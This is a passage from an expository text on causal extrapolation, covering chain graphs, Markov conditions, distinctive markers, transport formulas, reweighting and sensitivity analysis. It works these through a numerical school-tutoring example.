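A chain graph may also contain lines, which have no direction. To define chain graphs, Lauritzen and Sadeghi (2016), in *Unifying Markov Properties for Graphical Models*, first remove the arrows from a graph, leaving lines that divide the variables into groups called chain components. A variable with no lines is a component by itself. They then shrink each component to a single point and restore the arrows. The original graph is a chain graph if the result is a directed acyclic graph.

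The product rule now applies to whole components:

P(all variables) = ∏ P(component | parents of the component).

If no line directly joins two variables in a component, they are independent given the component's other variables and its parents. Statisticians have proposed several versions of the rest of the Markov condition for chain graphs, but the main ones give the same results for the simplest analogies.

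In Steel's graphs, arrows represent causes within a system and lines represent analogies between systems.

### A line between two cities

Let M be present if corrected practice raises scores in the first city, and let T be present if it does so in the second. E is a rise in the second city's scores after it buys the programme. F is a marker, something that the board can observe in its own schools before it buys anything. The graph is

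M — T → E, with another arrow T → F.

M and T form one chain component, while E and F are components by themselves. The joint probability is therefore

P(M, T, E, F) = P(M, T) · P(E | T) · P(F | T).

Suppose that in each city the mechanism is as likely to be present as absent, and that the probability is 0.8 that it is present in both or absent from both. Then the probability is 0.4 that both cities have the mechanism, 0.4 that neither does, and 0.1 for each of the two cases in which only one does. If the trial establishes that M is present, the probability of T rises from 0.5 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8.

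### Spurious analogies and distinctive markers

The board might look for further similarities. In the first city, tutored children scored higher than untutored ones. In the second, children who attend homework clubs score higher than those who don't. The same mechanism could explain both differences, but the second could also arise because keen parents send their children to the clubs and those children might do well anyway. In that case, the analogy between the mechanisms would be spurious even though the pattern of scores is similar.

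Steel describes this as a problem of underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. He proposes looking for distinctive markers, also called fingerprints. The board could check whether children at the clubs improve most on the topics they practised that month. Corrected practice would produce that pattern, whereas keen parents would more likely produce good results on all topics.

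Bayes' theorem shows how much this helps. The odds of T after finding a marker F are

(odds of T before) × P(F | T) / P(F | not T).

After the trial, the odds of T are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Suppose the pattern across topics has a probability of 0.9 if the mechanism is present and 0.1 otherwise. Finding it would multiply the odds by 9, to 36 to 1, and raise the probability of T to 0.97. Suppose higher scores at the clubs also have a probability of 0.9 if the mechanism is present, but 0.8 otherwise. Finding only these scores would multiply the original 4 to 1 odds by 1.125 and raise the probability of T to 0.82.

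Both markers are equally likely if the mechanism is present, but they differ in how often they occur without it, so counting resemblances between two systems is a poor guide. If all markers were independent given T, it would take 19 of the weaker kind to raise the odds as much as the stronger one.

The board also learns more from failing to find the stronger marker. The probability of T then falls from 0.8 to 0.31, whereas it falls only to 0.67 if the weaker marker is missing.

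### The circle as a Markov condition

In this graph, T is the only parent of E. It follows that

P(E | T, M) = P(E | T).

The extrapolator's circle can be stated as a Markov condition. Once the board knows whether the mechanism is present in its own schools, learning about the first city's mechanism doesn't change the probability that scores will rise.

However, the board usually has only partial evidence about T, so M remains informative. For example, suppose that scores rise with probability 0.7 if T is present and 0.2 if it is absent.

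| What the board knows about its own schools | Probability of E if M is present | Probability of E if M is absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| It has found the weak marker | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| It has found the distinctive marker | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| T is present | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

The circle is therefore a matter of degree. The more distinctive the marker, the closer the board comes to knowing T directly, and the less difference the trial makes. If the marker never occurred without the mechanism, finding it would make the trial redundant. This is one way to understand Steel's claim that the circle and distinctive markers are closely related.

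The last row overstates the circle problem because the calculation takes the 0.7 as given. Nobody in the second city has tried the programme, so the board would probably have to estimate that number from the first city's results. The trial would then matter even to a board that was certain about T. Toxicologists needed the rats in the aflatoxin case for a similar reason.

### Sunscreens and climate fingerprints

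Steel argues that chain graphs suggest further ways a study system can provide information about a target. His examples are nanomaterials in sunscreens and the fingerprints that climate scientists look for. Both can be read as cases where the study system helps researchers find a marker.

Many sunscreens contain particles of titanium dioxide or zinc oxide less than 100 nanometres across, which block ultraviolet light. Suppose researchers exposed cultured skin cells to such particles and found that the particles damaged the cells and left a particular chemical trace. This would be weak evidence that sunscreen damages people's skin, because the particles might never get through the outer layer of dead cells. But researchers would know what trace to look for in people who use sunscreen. They would also have some idea, from the unexposed cells, of how often the trace occurs without exposure to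 the particles.

In the graph, the experiment would contribute to P(F | T) and P(F | not T) even if it did not raise the probability of T. If M and T agreed only half the time, finding M would leave the probability of T at 0.5. Finding a distinctive marker like the one in the tutoring example would still raise it to 0.9.

Climate scientists face the same kind of problem, because rising temperatures show that the climate is warming but not why. A brighter sun and more greenhouse gas would both warm the lower atmosphere, but a brighter sun would also warm the stratosphere, the layer above, while more greenhouse gas would cool it. Scientists can't run the climate twice with different causes, so they simulate the pattern each cause would produce and compare these patterns with observations.

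The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Comparative Process Tracing and Climate Change Fingerprints* (online 2022) that such research has much in common with Steel's method, except that researchers simulate the mechanisms instead of finding them in an animal or another physical system. She also argues that the value of fingerprint studies depends on robustness and on the variety of the evidence.

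The probability calculations for markers support her view. If only one simulation predicts a cooler stratosphere, the prediction may be due to a peculiarity of that simulation, which would make the estimate of P(F | T) wrong. Agreement among different simulations makes this less likely, unless they share the same mistake. Variety matters because researchers can multiply the ratios for two markers only if the markers are independent both given T and given its absence. Two temperature records that rely on the same faulty instrument provide little more evidence than one.

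### What does a line mean?

An arrow from T to E means that changing T would change E. The meaning of a line between M and T is less clear. Lauritzen and Richardson (2002), in *Chain graph models and their causal interpretations*, warn that many simple and plausible readings of chain graphs are fallacious. They offer a valid one, in which a line represents feedback between two variables that has settled into an equilibrium.

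Contagion is the standard example, and *Network Causal Effect Estimation In Graphical Models Of Contagion And Latent Confounding* (2024) uses lines in this way. A sick mother may infect her child and the child may infect her again, so the severity of each one's illness affects the other's. Treating the line as shorthand for two arrows in opposite directions is one of the readings that fail in general.

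Suppose there is feedback between M and T, so that a process keeps updating each variable in response to the other. Whenever one is present, the other becomes present with probability 0.8, and whenever one is absent, the other becomes present with probability 0.2. In the long run, this process produces exactly the joint probabilities in the tutoring example. If someone intervenes and keeps M present, the process goes on updating T, which is then present 80 per cent of the time.

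Intervening on M therefore has the same effect on the probability of T as observing M. Green (2001), in his *Contribution to discussion of paper by Lauritzen and Richardson*, considered the relationship between intervening and observing central to their interpretation. This equivalence is plausible for a mother and child, but not for a study system and a target. For example, if geneticists gave rats a new enzyme, nobody would expect people to acquire it.

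Steel's lines therefore can't represent feedback. They make more sense as evidential links. Learning about M should change what researchers believe about T, but changing M would not change T. Chain graphs are suitable for this in principle. Andersson, Madigan and Perlman (2013), in *An Alternative Markov Property for Chain Graphs*, describe them as a way to represent causal and merely associative dependencies together.

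But this interpretation leaves the Markov condition without Lauritzen and Richardson's justification. For ordinary causal graphs, the standard argument is that the Markov condition follows if each variable depends only on its parents and an error term, which stands for everything else that affects it, and if all the error terms are independent. Even so, *Beware of the DAG!* (Dawid 2010) argues that causal conclusions from such graphs need more explicit justification than they usually get. An analogy between two species needs at least as much, since the line doesn't describe any process that produces the two mechanisms.

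### Would a hidden common cause do?

One could replace the line with ordinary arrows from a common cause. Rats and people may share a mechanism because they inherited it from the same ancestor, and two cities may share one because they follow the same national curriculum. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) uses lines for equilibrium and two-headed arrows for hidden common causes.

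In the tutoring example, the replacement is exact. Let A be the common cause, present with probability 0.5, and let M and T each match it with probability r, independently of each other. M and T agree if both match A or neither does, so

P(M and T agree) = r² + (1 − r)².

This equals 0.8 when r is about 0.887. All the probabilities for M, T, E and F are then the same as before, so no amount of data on those four variables could show whether the line or the common cause was correct.

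The two graphs do give different results for interventions. In the common-cause graph, giving rats a new enzyme leaves the probability that people have it at 0.5, as it should.

The graphs may also differ on whether further study systems add evidence. Suppose researchers find the mechanism in a third city. If all three cities share the common cause, the probability of T rises from 0.8 to 0.875, because the third city provides more evidence about A. If the graph instead has lines from the third city to the first and from the first to the second, the probability stays at 0.8, because the third city is irrelevant once researchers know about the first. One could add a line between the second and third cities, but then all three would be joined to each other and the lines would no longer imply any independence among them. The common cause explains more simply why finding the same result in several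 species is stronger evidence than finding it in one.

However, analogies can also hold for other reasons. A climate simulation resembles the climate because scientists built it from what they know about the climate, so the influence runs from the target to the study system. Laboratory sparks and lightning obey the same physical laws, but it would be odd to call a law a common cause.

Researchers can also create an association by choosing a study system that resembles the target. Suppose M and T are independent across all the species toxicologists might use, but toxicologists are four times as likely to adopt a species that agrees with people as one that doesn't. Among the species they adopt, M and T will agree with probability 0.8, even without a common cause.

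*Error AMP Chain Graphs* (2013) proves that, under one of the rival Markov conditions, every chain graph can be replaced by a directed acyclic graph with additional variables. The new graph implies the same independences among the original variables, provided that one hides some of the additional variables and looks only at cases selected by their values on the others. Lines are therefore not essential. They may still be convenient when researchers think two systems are analogous but don't know why, although the probability on the line is also hardest to defend in that situation.

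### Two stages and two Markov conditions

The rival conditions start to matter when the mechanism has more than one stage. Suppose that a poison leaves some amount of a harmful compound in the body, and that this compound then damages DNA. Let M₁ and M₂ be the amounts of compound and of damage in rats, and T₁ and T₂ the amounts in people. The chain graph has an arrow from each first stage to the second and a line across at each stage:

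M₁ → M₂, T₁ → T₂, M₁ — T₁ and M₂ — T₂.

Researchers have measured T₁ in blood samples and want to predict T₂. Do they gain anything from knowing M₁?

The older Markov condition, known as LWF after Lauritzen, Wermuth and Frydenberg, implies that M₁ is irrelevant to T₂ given both T₁ and M₂. The alternative by Andersson and colleagues, known as AMP, implies that M₁ is irrelevant to T₂ given T₁ alone. The two conditions lead to nearly opposite advice. Under LWF, M₁ may help researchers infer T₂ when they know only T₁, but not once they also know M₂. Under AMP, M₁ doesn't help when they know only T₁, but it may help once they also know M₂.

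A pair of equations shows why AMP has this consequence. It simplifies an example of Andersson and colleagues:

M₂ = M₁ + e
T₂ = T₁ + u

Here all four variables measure differences from their averages. The error terms e and u are independent of the first stages and stand for whatever makes the damage larger or smaller than the amount of compound would suggest. Suppose that both are normally distributed with the same variance, and that their correlation is 0.5, since the DNA of rats and people may be vulnerable for similar reasons. The best prediction of T₂ from the other three variables is then

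T₁ + 0.5 · (M₂ − M₁).

Suppose T₁ is 1. If M₁ is 1 and M₂ is 3, rats suffer more damage than the compound would suggest, and the prediction for people is 2. If M₁ and M₂ are both 3, rats suffer no more damage than expected, and the prediction is 1. M₁ therefore affects the prediction even though the researchers know T₁ and M₂, which contradicts LWF. But if they don't know M₂, they can't tell whether rats are unusually vulnerable, so M₁ is useless and the prediction is just T₁.

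AMP seems the better choice for this sort of extrapolation. The useful comparison is between how the compound does damage in rats and in people, and M₂ alone doesn't reveal that, since rats with a lot of damage may simply have a lot of the compound. Andersson and colleagues also quote the statistician David Cox's complaint that the LWF condition doesn't specify "a direct mode of data generation". Lauritzen and Richardson later supplied one, a feedback process, but rats and people don't interact in that way.

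The circle is more complicated with two stages. Under AMP, researchers who know T₁ learn nothing from M₁ alone, but they can still learn from the whole mechanism in rats. Under LWF, they can learn from M₂, and M₁ adds nothing further. Whether knowledge of the target makes the study system irrelevant therefore depends on which stages researchers know and which Markov condition applies.

Andersson and colleagues prove that the two conditions differ exactly when an arrow points to one end of a line and nothing directly connects the arrow's source to the line's other end. The graph M — T → E has no such arrow, so the conditions do not differ there. They would differ if the board added a cause of T, such as good training for the second city's tutors. Under AMP, learning about that training would tell us nothing about the first city's mechanism, while under LWF it might. Lauritzen and Sadeghi include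 both conditions in a single theory by using a different kind of line for each, so anyone who represents an analogy with a line still has to choose which kind to use.

### Where do the probabilities come from?

The result in the example depends heavily on the probability that M and T agree, and 0.8 was an invented number. Toxicologists could try to estimate this probability from past cases. If they had studied a mechanism in rats and people for 50 compounds and found that it agreed for 40 of them, 0.8 would be a natural estimate. But suppose that 10 of the compounds were mould poisons and that the species agreed on only 5 of those. A toxicologist with a new mould poison could use either 0.8 or 0.5, and with 0.5 the rats would be no help. Narrower classes of compounds are more relevant but provide fewer cases, and the graph doesn't determine which class to use. The past cases may also be unrepresentative,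 if researchers study people closely only when they already suspect a problem.

Even a reliable rate of agreement can mislead if the mechanism is rare. Suppose the mechanism has a probability of 0.1 in each species instead of 0.5, and the species still agree with probability 0.8. They then disagree with probability 0.2, which means 0.1 for each way of disagreeing. The probability that rats have the mechanism and people lack it is therefore 0.1, the same as the probability that rats have it at all, so finding it in rats would imply that people lack it. The two species agree so often only because both usually lack the mechanism. Researchers need the probability of T given M, which the rate of agreement alone doesn't provide.

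Without good records, researchers have to rely on general knowledge of biology or schooling and on their judgment, but they can check how much the answer depends on their estimate. The next table gives the probability of T in the tutoring example when the board knows that M is present and has found one marker.

| Probability that M and T agree | With the weak marker | With the distinctive marker |
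|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The board can be fairly confident with the distinctive marker even if its estimate of how alike the cities are is badly wrong, because most of its confidence comes from evidence about its own schools. With the weak marker, its conclusion depends almost entirely on that estimate, which may be a guess. If the board can't find a distinctive marker, it should try to find out why the two cities would share a mechanism before it relies on the analogy.

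## Reweighting and transport formulas

Even if the school board is confident that tutoring would raise scores in its city, it doesn't know by how much. To predict the gain, it can adjust the trial's result for known differences between the cities. The simplest adjustment is reweighting, which economists and statisticians use. Computer scientists have developed a general theory of transport formulas, which compute an effect in the target population from experimental results and data on that population.

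### Adjusting the trial's average

Suppose each school in the first city had one tutor, hired before the lottery, and that some of these tutors were strong and others weak. The department can then compare winners and losers of the lottery separately in each group of schools. It finds that tutoring added 8 points under strong tutors and 2 under weak ones. Since 70 per cent of the children in the trial were in schools with strong tutors, the average effect was

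0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2.

The second city has trouble hiring, and expects to find strong tutors for only 20 per cent of its children. It should therefore expect

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2.

A board that copied the trial's figure would expect almost twice as much.

Researchers can get the same answer by weighting each child in the trial. A child in a school with a strong tutor counts as 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29 of a child, and one in a school with a weak tutor counts as 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 30 per cent of children who had weak tutors carry 80 per cent of the total weight. By a standard approximation, a weighted trial of 1,000 children would be about as informative as an unweighted trial of 460.

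Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, give conditions under which this calculation is correct. The trial must have assigned the treatment at random. There must also be overlap, which means that every kind of tutor the second city would use also appears in the trial. Finally, location must be unconfounded. If Z is the strength of a school's tutor, this means that

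[Y₁, Y₀] ⊥ city | Z.

In words, among children whose tutors are equally strong, the city a child lives in is independent of the scores she would get with and without tutoring.

The proof begins with the average effect in the second city, which is the average of its effects at each value of Z, weighted by how common that value is there. Because location is unconfounded, the effect at each value of Z is the same in the first city. Because the department assigned tutoring there by lot, it can estimate that effect by comparing tutored and untutored children with the same value of Z.

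Randomly assigning treatment within a trial does not ensure that its participants are comparable to people in other cities. Hotz and colleagues point out that even choosing the trial's city at random wouldn't be enough. Researchers would have to assign people to cities at random, but in practice people choose where to live.

### Can the board check the assumption?

The condition on location is stronger than the board needs. If the second city's children would score 10 points lower both with and without tutoring, the condition would be false but the effect of tutoring would be the same. *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure* (2026) distinguishes the assumption that average outcomes carry over among people with the same characteristics from the weaker assumption that effects do.

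Whether the weaker assumption holds depends on how researchers measure the effect. Suppose untutored children average 40 points in one city and 30 in the other, and tutoring adds 8 in both. The differences are equal, but the ratios of tutored to untutored scores are 1.2 and about 1.27. A board that assumed equal ratios would predict a gain of 6 points in the second city instead of 8.

An advantage of the stronger assumption is that researchers can partly test it. Hotz and colleagues used data from four experiments with job-training programmes in different parts of the United States in the 1980s. None of the control groups had access to the programmes, so their later earnings should have matched once the researchers adjusted for differences between the people. Adjusting for earlier earnings and personal characteristics removed many of the differences for people who had worked in the previous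 year, but worked less well for people who hadn't. The results for trainees were similar, which suggests that differences between the programmes mattered little at many of the sites.

The school board could compare its children's current scores with those of untutored children in the first city. But a match would support only the assumption about Y₀, since children who do equally well without tutoring may still respond differently to it. A mismatch would be hard to interpret because some of the second city's children already go to homework clubs.

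Reweighting also can't correct for something that is the same for everyone in a place. A trial in one farming region, for instance, can't show how the local economy changes the effect of job training. Such features can matter a great deal. *From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2015) studied 166 replications of the natural experiment that uses the sex of a couple's first children to estimate the effects of family size. The study used results from some settings to predict the result in another. Characteristics of the whole setting reduced the prediction errors more than characteristics of individuals did. The second city might therefore learn more from trials in several cities than from a very detailed survey of the children in one.

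### Selection diagrams

The board can't tell from Hotz and colleagues' condition which variables to adjust for. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, address this with selection diagrams. A selection diagram is a causal graph for both populations, with added selection nodes that mark where they might differ. An arrow from a selection node S to a variable means that the process that determines the variable, or the unobserved factors that influence it, may differ between the populations. If no selection node points to a variable, the researchers assume that the process is the same in both.

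For tutoring, the board might draw

S → Z → Y ← X,

where X is tutoring, Z is again the tutor's strength and Y is the test score. The selection node points to Z because the second city has fewer strong tutors. It doesn't point to Y, so the board is assuming that tutors of a given strength produce the same results in both cities.

This diagram implies the transport formula

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z).

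Here do(x) means that someone sets X to x, as the department did by drawing lots, and the asterisks mark probabilities in the second city. To apply the formula, the board takes the trial's results at each value of Z and weights them by how common that value is in its own schools. The difference between the average scores with and without tutoring, computed this way, is 3.2.

The formula is valid if two conditions hold. First, once someone has set X, the selection node must affect Y only through Z, so that the trial's results at each value of Z apply in the second city. Second, X must not affect Z, so that the board can use the ordinary distribution of Z in its schools.

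If strong tutors add only 3 points in the second city, perhaps because they have to work in noisy halls, the true effect there is

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.

The formula still gives 3.2. The board's arithmetic is correct, but its diagram is missing a selection node pointing to Y.

### The same data can require different formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim's main example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply to New York, where people are older. If age affects how people respond to the treatment, and nothing else relevant differs, the researchers should reweight the results by age. But suppose they recorded only language skills, which are related to age but don't affect the outcome. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn languages earlier, the effect is the same in both cities, and reweighting by language skills would introduce an error. If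 New Yorkers have different skills because they are older, the researchers would be wrong to ignore the difference.

The school board could face this problem if it can't observe how strong tutors are but knows which ones have a teaching certificate. Suppose that in the first city all the strong tutors have one and none of the weak ones do. Tutoring then adds 8 points under certified tutors and 2 under the rest, although the certificate itself makes no difference. In the second city only 20 per cent of children would have a certified tutor, but 70 per cent might still have a strong one if certificates are expensive there and many strong tutors never got one. Reweighting by certificates would then give 3.2, when the true effect is 6.2. The board has to know whether certificates are rarer because strong tutors are rarer or because fewer strong tutors get certified, and it can't learn this from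 data on certificates alone.

A mediator requires another formula. If tutoring leads to different amounts of corrected practice in the cities, the board needs the distribution of practice that tutoring would produce in its own schools. Pearl and Bareinboim show that researchers can sometimes estimate this by observing people in the target who already receive the treatment. This is little help in predictive extrapolation, where nobody in the target has received the treatment yet.

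### A diagram with no formula

For some diagrams, no transport formula exists. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give the smallest one:

X → Y, X ← U → Y and S → Y,

where U is a cause of both X and Y that nobody has observed.

Suppose some parents in the second city already pay for tutoring much like the programme's. Their children average 60 points and the other children average 50. U is whether a child's parents are keen, and for simplicity all the keen parents pay and none of the others do. Tutoring might add 10 points, with keen parents making no other difference, or it might add nothing, with keen parents raising scores by 10 points in other ways. The second city's data fit both explanations, and the trial results can't rule out either one, because the selection node allows scores to depend on tutoring and parents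 differently in the second city than in the trial.

The board could solve the problem by comparing the two groups of children in its own city if there were no hidden cause, or by using the trial's result directly if there were no selection node.

Bareinboim and Pearl's proof works the same way. They construct two models that match on everything researchers could observe in either population and on every possible experiment in the study system. But if someone sets X to 1 in the target, the outcome is certain to occur in one model and has a probability of one half in the other. The same data fit both answers, so no formula could compute the right one from the data.

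They also describe an algorithm that works on any selection diagram. It either produces a correct formula or finds a structure in the diagram that makes a formula impossible. They prove that the algorithm is complete, meaning that it finds a formula whenever one exists.

This is a strong result, but only about what follows from a diagram that is taken as given, including every missing arrow and selection node. In its basic form, it also assumes that the same variables affect each other in both populations, though Bareinboim and Pearl explain how to relax this. It treats the relevant probabilities as known exactly, whereas a real trial only estimates them. "Impossible" here means impossible without further assumptions. For example, if the board could assume that scores are a simple sum of separate contributions, it might be able to calculate an effect that the diagram alone does not determine.

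### Three levels of difference

Pearl and Bareinboim admit that knowing which processes two populations share is more demanding than drawing a causal graph for one of them. Khosrowi argues that acquiring this knowledge will often lead back to the extrapolator's circle. His argument is about reweighting in economics, but it applies to selection diagrams too. The table shows what his three levels of difference mean for tutoring.

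| Level | Example from tutoring | How a selection diagram represents it | Does reweighting by tutor strength correct for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of moderators | 20 per cent of children have strong tutors instead of 70 | Selection node pointing to Z | Yes |
| Parameters | Strong tutors add 3 points instead of 8 | Selection node pointing to Y | No |
| Structure | The test covers nothing that tutors teach, so tutoring can't affect scores | An arrow present in only one city | No |

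Reweighting corrects for a difference at the first level only if there is none at the other two. To check the parameters, the board would have to find out how much strong tutors add in its own schools. If some children there already have tutors, the board could use existing data, but it would need to rule out other reasons why children with strong tutors improve more. It could instead run an experiment that varies both tutoring and the strength of the tutors, but that would measure the effect of tutoring in the second city directly, and the board would no longer need the first city's trial. The board would face the same difficulty if it tried to check every step of the structure.

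Khosrowi gives three reasons to doubt one possible defence of reweighting, that differences in parameters and structure usually have visible signs which researchers can use as additional variables. First, such signs may not exist. Second, some features, such as how people feel about a programme, may show only once the programme has begun. Third, researchers would have to know that a sign is related to the underlying difference in the same way in both populations, a requirement that can fail, as the example of the teaching certificates shows.

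Khosrowi is right that reweighting doesn't remove the need to know about parameters and structure. But the board may not need to know a parameter exactly. If it is confident that weak tutors would add 2 points, and can establish that strong tutors would add between 3 and 8, it can predict an average gain of between 2.2 and 3.2 points. The range is narrow because few of its children would have strong tutors. If 70 per cent did, the range would be 2.7 to 6.2. How carefully the board should check a parameter therefore depends partly on what share of the children it applies to.

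### Stating assumptions openly

Pearl and Bareinboim respond to worries about unsupported assumptions by arguing that every extrapolation relies on assumptions, and that a diagram at least makes them explicit. They complain that the literature on external validity consists mostly of lists of threats, with hardly any statements of what would justify an extrapolation. They write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A critic who sees the board's diagram can object specifically that noisy halls would make strong tutors less effective, and the board then knows what to investigate.

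However, assumptions expressed by missing arrows are easy to overlook. Malinsky (2024), in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, argues that when researchers use a graph to estimate an effect, wrongly leaving out an arrow is riskier than wrongly including one, because a missing arrow can bias the estimate, while an unnecessary one allows for more possibilities than there are. He also reports that health researchers have published hundreds of graphs with missing arrows but rarely test them, even though many of the missing arrows have implications that data could contradict. The same caution suggests adding a selection node whenever there is doubt, but a diagram with selection nodes everywhere would give the board no reason to use the trial.

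### How much depends on an assumption?

Researchers can also calculate how wrong an assumption would have to be before it changed the conclusion, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, do this for moderators that nobody has measured. They assume that the effect of the treatment changes linearly with the moderator. If it changes at a constant rate, then

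true effect in the target = reweighted effect + strength × imbalance.

Strength is how much the effect changes when the moderator increases by one unit. Imbalance is how much higher the moderator's average is in the target than in the trial, among people who are alike in the variables researchers did measure.

For example, suppose tutoring adds 4 points more for children who speak the language of instruction at home, and the share of such children is 30 percentage points lower in the second city at every level of tutor strength. The correction is 4 × (−0.3) = −1.2, so the effect there is 2.0 points instead of 3.2. If the board knew only that the difference in effect was at most 4 points and the difference in shares was at most 30 percentage points in either direction, it could conclude that the effect was between 2.0 and 4.4 points.

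To judge what limits are plausible, Asiaee and colleagues compare the missing moderator with an observed one. In the trial, strong tutors added 6 points more than weak ones, and their share is 50 percentage points lower in the second city. Multiplying the two gives −3, the difference between 6.2 and 3.2. A missing moderator that mattered as much as tutor strength could lower the prediction by another 3 points, to 0.2. To compare variables on different scales, Asiaee and colleagues measure a variable's importance by the share of variation it explains beyond what the observed variables explain.

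The noisy halls also fit this framework. They make tutoring 5 points less effective for the 20 per cent of children with strong tutors, so they lower the average effect by 1 point. A difference in parameters can therefore come from an unrecorded moderator. But if no school in the first city had noisy halls, the trial would provide no evidence about how strong this moderator is, and the board would have to get its limits from another source. The board would have particular difficulty if a quiet room is what Cartwright calls a support factor, a condition without which tutoring does not work at all.

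A second method doesn't require researchers to describe the missing moderator. Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, use a number Λ to limit how much outcomes can differ between the trial and the target among people with the same treatment and measured characteristics. If Λ is 1, the outcomes have the same distribution, which is the usual assumption. If Λ is 2, any outcome must be at least half and at most twice as likely in the target as in the trial. The difference could come from missing moderators, another version of the treatment, or people affecting each other.

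Suppose that after reweighting, 60 per cent of tutored children and 45 per cent of untutored children would pass the test, a gain of 15 percentage points. Let Λ be 1.1. In the worst case, failures among tutored children rise from 40 to 44 per cent, so 56 per cent pass. Passes among untutored children rise from 45 to 49.5 per cent, which reduces the gain to 6.5 points. In the best case, the gain is about 23 points. The range first includes zero at a Λ of about 1.18, called the tipping point. The conclusion that tutoring helps is therefore robust only to fairly small differences in outcomes.

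This worst case may be too pessimistic. It requires the second city's children to do worse than expected with tutoring and also better than expected without it. Noisy halls and homework clubs could together have those effects, but a general difference in maths ability would shift both results in the same direction.

The bounds also reflect uncertainty that an ordinary confidence interval leaves out. In one simulation with an important moderator missing, a standard interval around the reweighted estimate included the true effect only about 70 per cent of the time. Larger trials made this worse, because the interval shrank around the wrong value. With Λ set to 2, the bounds always included the true effect, but they were more than three times as wide.

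Someone still has to decide which values of strength, imbalance or Λ are plausible, and that takes knowledge the methods don't supply. But they answer part of Khosrowi's objection, because the board doesn't have to show that the cities' parameters are equal. If tutoring is worth its cost for any gain above 2 points, a range from 2.2 to 3.2 is enough to justify buying it. If the gain has to be at least 3, the board needs to find out more about how its strong tutors would do.

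### Pooling several studies

With several trials, the board could average their results or check whether they agree, but either use requires the trials to have measured the same thing. In *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* (2024), Slough and Tyson treat external validity as a property of a mechanism rather than of any single finding, and ask what studies must have in common before researchers can combine them. They call studies target-equivalent if they aim to estimate the same quantity. To do so, the studies must use the same treatment, compare it with the same alternative and measure the outcome in the same way. The mechanism must also have the same effect in each setting.

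Differences in what a treatment is compared with are easy to miss. Suppose that in both the first city and a third one, tutoring raises scores by 6 points compared with no help, and homework clubs raise them by 4. A study in the first city compares tutoring with no help and finds a gain of 6 points, while a study in the third compares it with homework clubs and finds a gain of 2. The results differ even though children respond identically in both places. Averaging the two results gives 4 points, which is not the effect of tutoring compared with either alternative.

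Differences in measurement can have similar consequences. Researchers who combine studies often divide each effect by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread. If tutoring adds 6 points on the same test in two cities, but the standard deviation is 12 in one and 20 in the other, the standardised effects are 0.5 and 0.3. A reader could easily mistake the difference for evidence that tutoring works better in the first city.

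Reweighting can help researchers compare trials by adjusting one trial's results to the population of another. *Comparing randomized trials* (2026) points out that the adjusted result may still differ from the other trial's own result, because taking part in one trial may affect people differently from taking part in the other. For instance, researchers in one trial may visit schools more often. The results therefore agree only under further assumptions.

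*Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) proposes using several studies to detect moderators that nobody has measured. Differences between the studies' results are informative once researchers have matched the treatments, comparisons and measures. If tutoring adds 8 points under strong tutors in one city and 3 in another, and chance is an unlikely explanation, something other than the tutors' strength must be affecting the results. The board would then have evidence that its prediction of 3.2 might be too high, without running a trial in its own schools.

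## Support factors and changing the target

The school board can use a transport formula to predict the size of a gain only if it already has reason to think that tutoring works in much the same way in its schools as in the first city's. Cartwright argues that a good trial shows that a programme worked somewhere, and that we need further premises to conclude that it will work here.

Joyce and Cartwright, in *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice*, contrast both claims with a general one, "It works". People often use the general claim as an intermediate step, reasoning that tutoring worked in the first city, so tutoring works, so it will work in the second. Joyce and Cartwright think this approach is unrealistic and want researchers to study directly what makes a local prediction reliable. The general claim is also more than the board needs, since tutoring could fail in most cities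 and still succeed in this one.

A direct argument would go like this:

- Tutoring raised scores in the first city.
- It can play the same causal role in the second city.
- The support factors it needs in order to play that role are present there.
- Therefore tutoring will raise the scores of at least some children in the second city.

The trial supports only the claim about the first city. Suppose the board is 95 per cent sure of that claim. Given that claim, it is 80 per cent sure that tutoring can play the same role in its own schools, and given both, it is 70 per cent sure that the support factors are present. The probability that all three premises are true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.53. A flawless trial would raise this only to 0.56. If the board investigated the support factors and became 95 per cent sure of them, the probability would rise to 0.72. The board might instead discover,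 before hiring anyone, that one of the factors is missing.

### Causes as parts of a sufficient set

Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), connect support factors with the philosopher J. L. Mackie's 1974 account of causes. In their example, a house burns down because someone left the television on. The television could not have caused the fire without other conditions, such as faulty wiring and nearby material that caught fire. Together these conditions were sufficient for the fire, and without the television the others would not have started it. But the set was not necessary, because a dropped cigarette could also have burned the house down. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an Insufficient but Non-redundant part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition.

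Tutoring fits this pattern. It might raise a child's score if she attends, the room is quiet and the tutor can explain fractions. A parent's help at home might also raise her score without any tutoring.

Deaton and Cartwright express the idea in an equation. In the notation of the tutoring example, it is

scoreᵢ = θ(wᵢ)·Xᵢ + other causes,

where X again shows whether child i gets tutoring, w lists her support factors, and θ(w) is the effect that tutoring has on a child with those factors. Two cities therefore have the same average effect only if θ(w) has the same average in both.

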